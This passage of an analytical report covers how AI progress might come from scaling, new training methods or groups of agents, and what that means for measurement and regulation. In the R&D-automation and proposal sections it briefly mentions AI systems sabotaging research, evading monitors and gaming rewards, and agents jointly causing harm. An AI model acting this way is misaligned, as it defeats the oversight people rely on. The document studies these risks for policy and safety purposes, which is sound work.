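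A modest change in the overall pace can also hide a much larger change in research. Suppose algorithms supply 55 of every 100 units of growth and compute supplies 45. If the total doubles to 200 and compute still supplies 45, algorithms must supply 155, or 2.8 times as much as before. Cotra estimates a factor of 2.5 to 3 by similar reasoning, but uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI. If algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of research labour, researchers would need to get 4 to 9 times as much done to produce that speed-up. She thinks the figure may now be about ten, since faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, though this estimate rests on a chain of assumptions. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about twelve, based on impressions of their own work.

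For groups of AI systems, how the gain changes from one model generation to the next is more informative than its size today. In one of Anthropic's tests, a recent model was far better than the others at combining facts that different agents held. If later models repeat this, and groups start to win on tasks where they used to lose, organisation is becoming more important. Evaluators could check this fairly cheaply by rerunning the same small set of comparisons with each new model.

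The time rivals take to catch up helps tell the paths apart only if their compute is also known. If compute grows fourfold a year and nothing else differs, a company with half as much as the leader should catch up in six months. A lead that lasts much longer than the difference in compute would explain suggests a secret method or better organisation. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 in November, between Anthropic's August (174.6) and September (177.4) releases. The real gap may be smaller, because Anthropic tested Claude with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with public ones.

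A short gap doesn't rule out a new method, though. Companies hire each other's staff and can sometimes work out a rival's method from its products. A method that spreads within weeks would look much like scaling on this measure.

Famous results such as the Navier–Stokes proof are hard to use as evidence for one path over another, even if someone pays to repeat the work with a single agent. Later models may learn a proof in training once it is public, so the comparison has to use a model trained before publication, with no access to the proof.

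### Christiano's output-doubling test

Other signposts come from the economy instead of AI models. Paul Christiano proposed the best-known one in 2018 as a definition of a slow takeoff. As AI Impacts words it, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. At 3 percent, doubling takes about 23 years, so even a slow takeoff in this sense would be an enormous change.

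AI Impacts looked for past doublings of world output that weren't preceded by a doubling over a period four times as long. It found only two likely cases, one between 10,000 and 4000 BC and the other between 4000 and 3000 BC. The industrial revolution, which people use to define transformative AI, isn't one of them, so a takeoff that fails Christiano's test would be more abrupt, relative to the growth before it, than the industrial revolution was.

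*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a post on LessWrong, argues that AI could develop gradually and still fail the test. It divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. The AI part can grow quickly for years while it is too small to noticeably affect total output, then dominate the economy soon after its effect becomes noticeable.

A comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple calculation. If AI can fully replace human work, world output is AI output plus human output. Suppose AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 to 300 percent of human output. In the four years before that, AI output grows from about 1 percent to 100 percent of human output, which almost doubles world output. Ordinary growth in human output supplies the rest, so world output completes a four-year doubling before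 its first one-year doubling begins.

With faster growth in AI output, the same calculation gives the opposite result. The table keeps human output constant for simplicity.

| Yearly growth in AI output | AI output at the start of the first one-year doubling, compared with human output | Growth in world output over the previous four years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 100% | 98% |
| 4-fold | 50% | 50% |
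| 5-fold | 33% | 33% |
| 10-fold | 12.5% | 12.5% |

If AI output grew tenfold a year, AI would produce only a ninth of world output at the start of the year in which the total doubled. AI output grows at the same rate throughout this example, without a sudden jump. The test therefore measures how fast AI changes the economy, but provides little evidence about which path is responsible. Scaling alone could fail the test, and a new method could pass it if it spread slowly.

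The test may also come too late to be useful. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. A four-year doubling of world output that ended by then would have had to start in 2023, and output has grown much more slowly than that. Statistical agencies also need time to collect and revise the figures. By the time they confirmed even a slow takeoff, AI could already have changed military power or become too hard for people to control.

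Economic output could stay flat at first even if companies were using AI heavily. Staff may spend months reorganising a business around AI before the business produces more, and AI research is a small part of the economy. A doubling of output in four years would be very strong evidence that AI had become transformative, but the absence of such growth today is only weak evidence that transformation is far off.

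### Measuring the automation of AI research

Data from inside AI companies could give earlier warning. In March 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues) proposed 14 metrics to track how much AI research is automated, whether automation speeds up progress, and whether people can still oversee the work.

| Source | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's performance on research tasks; the performance of people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks; how often oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research; misaligned behaviour; the yearly fall in compute needed for a given score |
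| Surveys | How much staff think AI helps them; AI's role in high-stakes decisions |
| Records of daily work | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work at different levels of oversight; real attempts by AI to subvert research |
| Company data | The number of researchers and how much their performance varies; how the company divides its compute; compute's share of research spending; what AI may do with or without human approval |

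Of these metrics, the fall in compute needed to reach a given score most directly measures improvement in methods. Comparing human-AI teams with AI alone shows whether people still add something, though the result depends on the people's skill and how the team divides its work.

Other metrics are ambiguous on their own, such as the share of a company's research spending that goes to compute rather than researchers. That share could rise because AI is replacing researchers or because the company is paying for a bigger training run. Data on how the company divides its compute could show which explanation is right. If the extra compute runs AI agents for the company's own staff, automation is probably increasing, but if it goes into one large training run, scaling is the simpler explanation.

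Chan and colleagues stress that the metrics work best in combination. For example, if AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions and its work contains more defects, oversight may be falling behind. They suggest companies could report the most sensitive figures, such as attempts at sabotage, to governments in confidence. Outsiders can estimate other figures, including the number of researchers, from public sources.

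Companies have begun to publish similar data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates compute. It is harder to decide what actions the numbers should trigger. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Chan and colleagues set no clear limit on automation. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had proposed one for the metrics they report.

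Cotra describes Anthropic's threshold for the overall pace of AI progress. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if automation, as opposed to extra compute or other inputs, is a plausible cause. This is close to a good signpost because the second condition excludes a speed-up that comes only from scaling.

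On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. One day earlier, in a document published with Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said it didn't think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, but a company's forecast about its own models is weaker evidence than a measured change.

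Detailed compute records would be harder to dispute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log each computing job with its purpose, model, chip type and hours of use, then publish totals. In its example, a company working at full speed uses 66 percent of its compute to develop new capabilities, while one that has slowed down uses 20 percent. Dean and Larsen think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough to distinguish those two cases, but not to detect a small shift towards experiments.

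### Anthropic's December 2026 proposal

Much of the recent debate is about whether one number can track AI progress well enough to decide when to slow it. In November, Pachocki of OpenAI proposed that laboratories set common limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements. Loss summarises a broad range of abilities and doesn't saturate as easily as a benchmark. Developers can also measure it before the reinforcement learning (RL) stage, during which a model may become more dangerous.

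Kaplan replied on December 4 that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a limit, one of which is that it doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. As Faisal explains, a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 was more capable.

Companies could also make their loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for low loss and the finished product could be just as good. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's examples of how to do this include changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pre-training and using a different training objective. To score worse on a capability index, by contrast, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the result.

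The third drawback is that a limit on pre-training could push companies towards smaller base models with much heavier RL, in which case the measurement would change the path it was meant to track.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measurements. The first is a capability index, applied after all training is complete. The second tests whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it. The third tracks how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved people remain. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, with access similar to staff's, to test models before release.

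Loss and the capability index are more useful together than separately. If the index rises while loss stays the same, the gain probably comes from RL, longer reasoning or the software around the model. If loss falls while training compute stays the same, the company has probably found better data or a better pre-training method. If loss falls about as much as a scaling law predicts for the added compute, scaling alone can explain the drop.

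Faisal notes that only the shapes of the loss curves can be compared between companies, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. The proposal also doesn't isolate the group path, because an index score could come from one agent or a thousand, and none of the added measurements shows which.

### What blurs the signals

Including unreleased models can change the apparent shape of progress. In September, Anthropic had an internal model that scored 181.8, higher than any model it had released by early December. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. With internal models included, the pace seems to have increased, and the estimated speed-up rises from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold.

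A single step could come from one unusually large training run or a one-off improvement in method, while a lasting speed-up is more likely if AI keeps making research faster. METR saw internal scores and data on compute for each type of training, which could help settle the question, but Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from seeing much of the evidence.

Undisclosed compute causes a similar problem. One outside commentator guessed that Mythos Preview used about 10^27 operations, which would make its five-month lead look like a result of scaling. Kaplan's figure of 10^26 doesn't settle this, because the reply to backslashN allows for exceptions and Mythos could be one. In the illustrative update, hiding the compute cut the probability of a new method from 67 to 33 percent.

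Benchmarks become noisier measures of capability as models approach the maximum score. With the S-shaped curve from earlier and α = 4, a model one unit above a benchmark's difficulty scores 98.2 percent. Another half unit of capability, which is almost nine months of progress at the rate since April 2024, raises the score only to 99.8 percent. A few faulty questions could hide that gain. Kinniment and colleagues also report that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

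*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests using problems that nobody has solved. These leave more room for improvement, and models can't have memorised the answers. But a company may announce its successes without saying how many problems it tried or how much it spent on them. A solved problem would help tell the paths apart only if the company published every attempt, with the compute and number of agents used for each.

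A product sold as one model may also run many agents internally. If it uses ten agents, each with as many tokens as one agent would normally get, Ord's formula implies that it performs like one agent with three to five times the tokens. A tester who sees only the final answer could mistake the gain for a better model. Companies could prevent this mistake by reporting the number of agents and total tokens with every score.

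Gains that move from a group into a single model are harder to trace. Developers can train a model on the best work of thousands of agents, and the next version may then solve the same problems alone. The improvement would look like the result of better training, although the data came from organising agents into a group. To assign credit correctly, an evaluator would need to know where the training data came from and how much compute the group used to create it.

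## What each path would mean for safety and governance

Governments can count the tens of thousands of chips that a large training run needs. They would find it much harder to notice a new training method, which might fit into a few pages of code, or to control a group of agents with hundreds of owners. The table compares what would happen if each path supplied most of the gains.

| | Scaling | New method | Groups of AI systems |
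|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Years, while companies buy chips and build data centres | Perhaps only months, if the work stays inside one laboratory | Uncertain, because a network may pass a threshold without anyone noticing |
| Who can reach the frontier | A few rich companies, then more as costs fall | One laboratory at first, then anyone who learns the method and has enough chips | Anyone who can hire or attract enough capable agents |
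| What developers have to make safe | A trained model | A way of learning, and whatever the system learns later | The group and the rules its members follow |
| Policies that work best | Compute thresholds and chip controls | Inspection inside laboratories and tests of ability | Liability, identity checks and limits on connection |

### Compute thresholds and chip controls

Scaling is the easiest path to regulate because it depends on the most advanced chips and on big data centres. Few companies can make the chips, and the data centres take a long time to build. A government can restrict chip sales and require companies to report large training runs. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a run 100 times larger than today's is more than three years away.

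However, people can evade chip controls. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that members of Congress questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang in December about chips that allegedly reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of this.

Several safety laws also use training compute to determine which models they cover. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) compares the three American state laws, which all define a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk.

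| Law | Threshold (operations) | Start | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | January 2027 | The same, but report within 72 hours |
| Illinois, AI Safety Act | 10^26 | January 2027 | The same as New York, plus yearly outside audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | August 2025 for new models | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents |

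In the three states, only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have to publish a safety framework. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a report when they release a frontier model (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*).

A fixed threshold for training compute covers fewer dangerous models as methods improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 10^25 in two years. At sixfold a year, the same drop takes about 15 months. Cheaper hardware also allows more developers to train such models. At the usual estimated rates of improvement in hardware and algorithms, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $1.1 million in three years.

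Anthropic's disclosure about training compute suggests that the state thresholds may already be too high, since most of its 2026 models, including some at the frontier, were trained with less compute than the thresholds. 机器之心 cites Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that many used far less. A model can therefore be among the best in the world without legally being a frontier model. The laws also count later modifications, so further training could bring such a model above the threshold.

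Critics of an earlier California bill, SB 1047, had warned that a fixed threshold could eventually cover routine models while missing smaller, more efficient ones with dangerous abilities (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). California's technology department can recommend new definitions to the legislature, but New York's regulator can change them itself, which should be faster.

Thresholds may still work for the most capable models. In a reply to backslashN, a commenter guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and that newer methods have made training three times as efficient. Matching Fable 5.0 would then still take 10^26 operations. How reassuring that is depends on how capable a model must be to be dangerous.

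### Safety methods that might not carry over

Developers designed many of their safety methods for language models. They can monitor a model's written reasoning, for example, only if it reasons in words. They can train a model to judge its own answers against written principles only once it understands them. An AI that learned mainly by trial and error, with little human text, might not understand those principles until late in training. Tools for interpreting a network's internal activity may also need rebuilding for a different kind of network.

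Continual learning can also make test results out of date. Suppose a company tests a system in January and releases it in February, and by June the system has learned from millions of customers. The January results would then describe an earlier version of the system. The company would have to keep testing it, or limit what it can learn between tests.

Other safety measures depend less on how the AI works. A company can run any system in an isolated environment, restrict which files it can open, log its actions and test its behaviour. Training on human preferences could work for other systems that learn from rewards, although those systems might learn to game the rewards.

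It is hard to know how much safety work would carry over to a new method, because no alternative to language models has come close to matching their general abilities. Reasoning training, a partial precedent, gave developers more written reasoning to monitor, but Tomašev and colleagues note that long chains of reasoning also introduce new risks. A new method could likewise make some safety problems easier and others harder.

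### A sudden lead on existing computers

A laboratory with a better method might not need to build anything new. If the method made training 100 times as efficient, a model that previously took 10^26 operations could be matched with 10^24, which is below every threshold in the table. Steven Byrnes's guess for brain-like AI, about 2 × 10^22 operations, is one five-hundredth of even the European threshold. Rivals and regulators might not learn of the method until the laboratory released a product or someone leaked it.

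One reply is that a few companies already own most of the large computers needed to take full advantage of such a method. With a hundredfold gain in efficiency, a laboratory that can run 10^26 operations would get the equivalent of 10^28, while a small group that can run 10^23 would get the equivalent of 10^25. The laboratory would still be a thousand times ahead, and it could run far more copies of the finished system. Regulators could therefore watch the largest data centres without knowing which method would come next.

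This reply is good if the main worry is that one group will overpower everyone else, since that probably takes a lot of compute. It is less convincing for weapons. If helping to design a biological weapon used to require a model trained with 10^26 operations, the new method would let a group build such a model with 10^24, however far ahead the largest laboratory was. Inspectors also can't tell from outside a data centre which method is running there, so they would need access to the work itself.

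### Why testing one model can miss a group's danger

Developers usually test one model at a time, but a group of agents can cause harm that no member would cause alone. Suppose one agent lists the software a hospital uses, a second finds a known flaw in it, and a third writes a program that exploits the flaw. Each task could be part of ordinary security work. Pricing programs can also learn to keep prices high by watching the market, without exchanging messages. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) argues more generally that a group can be unsafe even if every agent in it follows its own rules.

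One agent's mistake can also lead other agents to make mistakes. If each agent that starts panic selling shares prompts an average of 0.9 others to do the same, a panic that starts with one agent will involve about ten. If the average is 1.1, the panic can keep growing until no agents are left to join or somebody stops it. Testing each agent alone can't show which will happen, because the average depends on how the agents are connected.

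Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that a group of agents might be easier to govern than one very capable model, because the messages between agents may be easier to inspect than the reasoning inside the model. This advantage would shrink if agents began exchanging their internal activity directly instead of writing messages.

### Proposed rules for agent markets

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes several layers of protection, in case any one of them fails. Each agent, including any created by another agent, would have an unforgeable identity linked to a legal owner, so a victim could find out whom to sue. However, if a thousand agents each contributed a little to the harm, a court might struggle to decide who was responsible.

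Some developers want agents to be more independent. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents own digital wallets and have identities that don't depend on any human operator. If a network built this way became popular, agents without a responsible owner could do business there.

Reputation could discourage cheating even when going to court is too slow. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) analyses when this works. Suppose a good reputation earns an agent an extra $100 a week and takes ten weeks to rebuild under a new identity that costs $50. Cheating then costs the agent $1,050, so a customer shouldn't trust it with $3,000 on reputation alone. If it can use fake customers to rebuild its reputation in a week, cheating costs only $150.

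Tomašev and colleagues would therefore also require a deposit before an agent takes on high-stakes work. With a $5,000 deposit, cheating on the $3,000 job would no longer pay. They suggest that an independent AI overseer decide when an agent has cheated, but acknowledge that AI judges would need protection from manipulation.

Limiting connections between agents would help contain failures. In the share-selling example, halving the number of agents each one influences would reduce the average from 1.1 to 0.55, so the panic would involve about two agents. Markets could also use circuit breakers that automatically slow or stop trading when activity looks abnormal.

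A small charge per message would discourage agents from flooding the market with requests. At a tenth of a cent each, 10 million messages would cost $10,000. But the 2.7 million messages in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work would have cost only $2,700, so the charge would do little to stop a well-funded group.

The main objection to isolating agents is that they are useful because they affect the outside world. Each connection that lets an agent book a flight or pay a supplier is also a way for harm to get out. People could approve important actions, but there may be too many to check. If 10,000 agents each make one request an hour and each check takes two minutes, a company needs over 330 reviewers working at once. *Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev and colleagues, adds that no single company or country can isolate the agent economy alone, because others can keep their own connections open.

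Safety checks may also put careful companies at a disadvantage. Suppose an unsafe agent charges $100 for a job and causes $30 of damage on average, while a safer one charges $110 and causes $5. Customers who don't pay for the damage will choose the unsafe agent. If owners had to buy insurance at a fair price, the unsafe agent would cost $130 in total and the safer one $115. But insurers would have to estimate the damage in advance, which is hard for complex tasks.

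### What current laws and bills would reach

In the first week of December 2026, three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI were pending in the US Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest proposal. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. It would also let the government's AI standards centre set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing models. In effect, the centre could ban fully automated AI research. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes the proposal as a set of minimum requirements that states could add to (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan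 AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The original July version focused on the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

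The table shows how far each law or bill would probably reach.

| Law or bill | Scaling | New method | Groups of AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Cover models above 10^26 operations, including internal use | Miss a capable model that took less compute | Cover frontier models in a group, but not groups of smaller models |
| EU AI Act | Covers general-purpose models above 10^25 operations | The European Commission can add efficient models, but the Act mostly applies once a model is on the market | Covers models and some of their uses, but not a network that nobody provides |
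| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Could limit growth in inputs or capabilities | Evaluators could test a system before internal use | Developers would be liable for unintended harm to others, if victims can trace it |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before release | May miss a system that stays inside a company | Approving each model doesn't show what a group of them will do |
| FRONTIER Act | Allows the government to block dangerous models | Depends on evaluators recognising the danger without binding standards | Has the same weakness as approving models one at a time |

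State laws also have a gap for groups of AI systems. Their definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving a frontier model. Thousands of small frauds by cooperating agents could together cause more damage than that without any single fraud meeting the threshold.

The main weakness of the SAFE AI Act is its timing. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the act in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher before then.

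Earlier proposals had made little progress. In September, Stanciuc (2026) described three in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*: Kennedy's bill, Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence and a safety bill from Josh Hawley. None had a date for a vote.

### Measures that help on every path

Independent evaluators inside companies would be useful on all three paths. They could see a company preparing a large training run, running early tests of a new method or using a group of agents to do research. Anthropic plans to admit evaluators from several organisations. METR's study at Anthropic shows the limits of a voluntary arrangement, because METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence but couldn't publish the evidence itself.

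Incident reports, whistleblower protections and good security against theft also help on all three paths. A reliable way to shut systems down helps too, though for a group of AI systems it has to stop every task that one agent has passed to another.

Other measures reduce the risk on one path but increase it on another. Limits on training compute give companies a reason to look for more efficient methods, and chip controls do the same for countries that can't buy enough chips. A government that limits compute should therefore also watch research on efficiency more closely. Strict limits on communication between agents might push companies towards one larger model. Publishing a new method lets outsiders study its safety, but also helps small groups use it.

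### Whether to slow down

People who want to slow AI development argue that safety research and public institutions need time to catch up. Kaplan thinks nobody should allow recursive improvement without human oversight while developers remain unsure how to align AI. Jakub Pachocki proposes that laboratories agree not to cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A commenter under backslashN's post notes that Anthropic has already delayed a large pre-training run until January 2027.

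Opponents worry about losing the benefits of AI and falling behind other countries. Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the original FRONTIER Act, wants regulation to keep pace "without undermining American innovation". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes similar concerns in the federal government, which has opposed state regulation. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports requiring transparency, but argues that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. That is a good argument against fixing a compute threshold for ten years, but a weaker one against proposals like the SAFE AI Act, which would let a regulator adjust the limits.

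A pause might also fail because others continue in secret. Plan A, one proposal for an international agreement, would make advances in algorithms public, on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every computer cluster large enough to use them. Suppose the agreement freezes the frontier at models trained with 10^27 operations, while a secret project can use 10^24. If public algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the project catches up in 6.3 years, or in 4.2 years if the frontier is frozen at 10^26. If they become six times as efficient each year, it catches up in 3.9 or 2.6 years, respectively.

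This is why backslashN calls Anthropic's disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. But a pause of two and a half years could be valuable if AI would otherwise become superhuman within a year or two. The pause could last longer if the agreement also slowed research on efficiency or kept the results secret, though inspectors would find either much harder to verify than the number of chips in a data centre.
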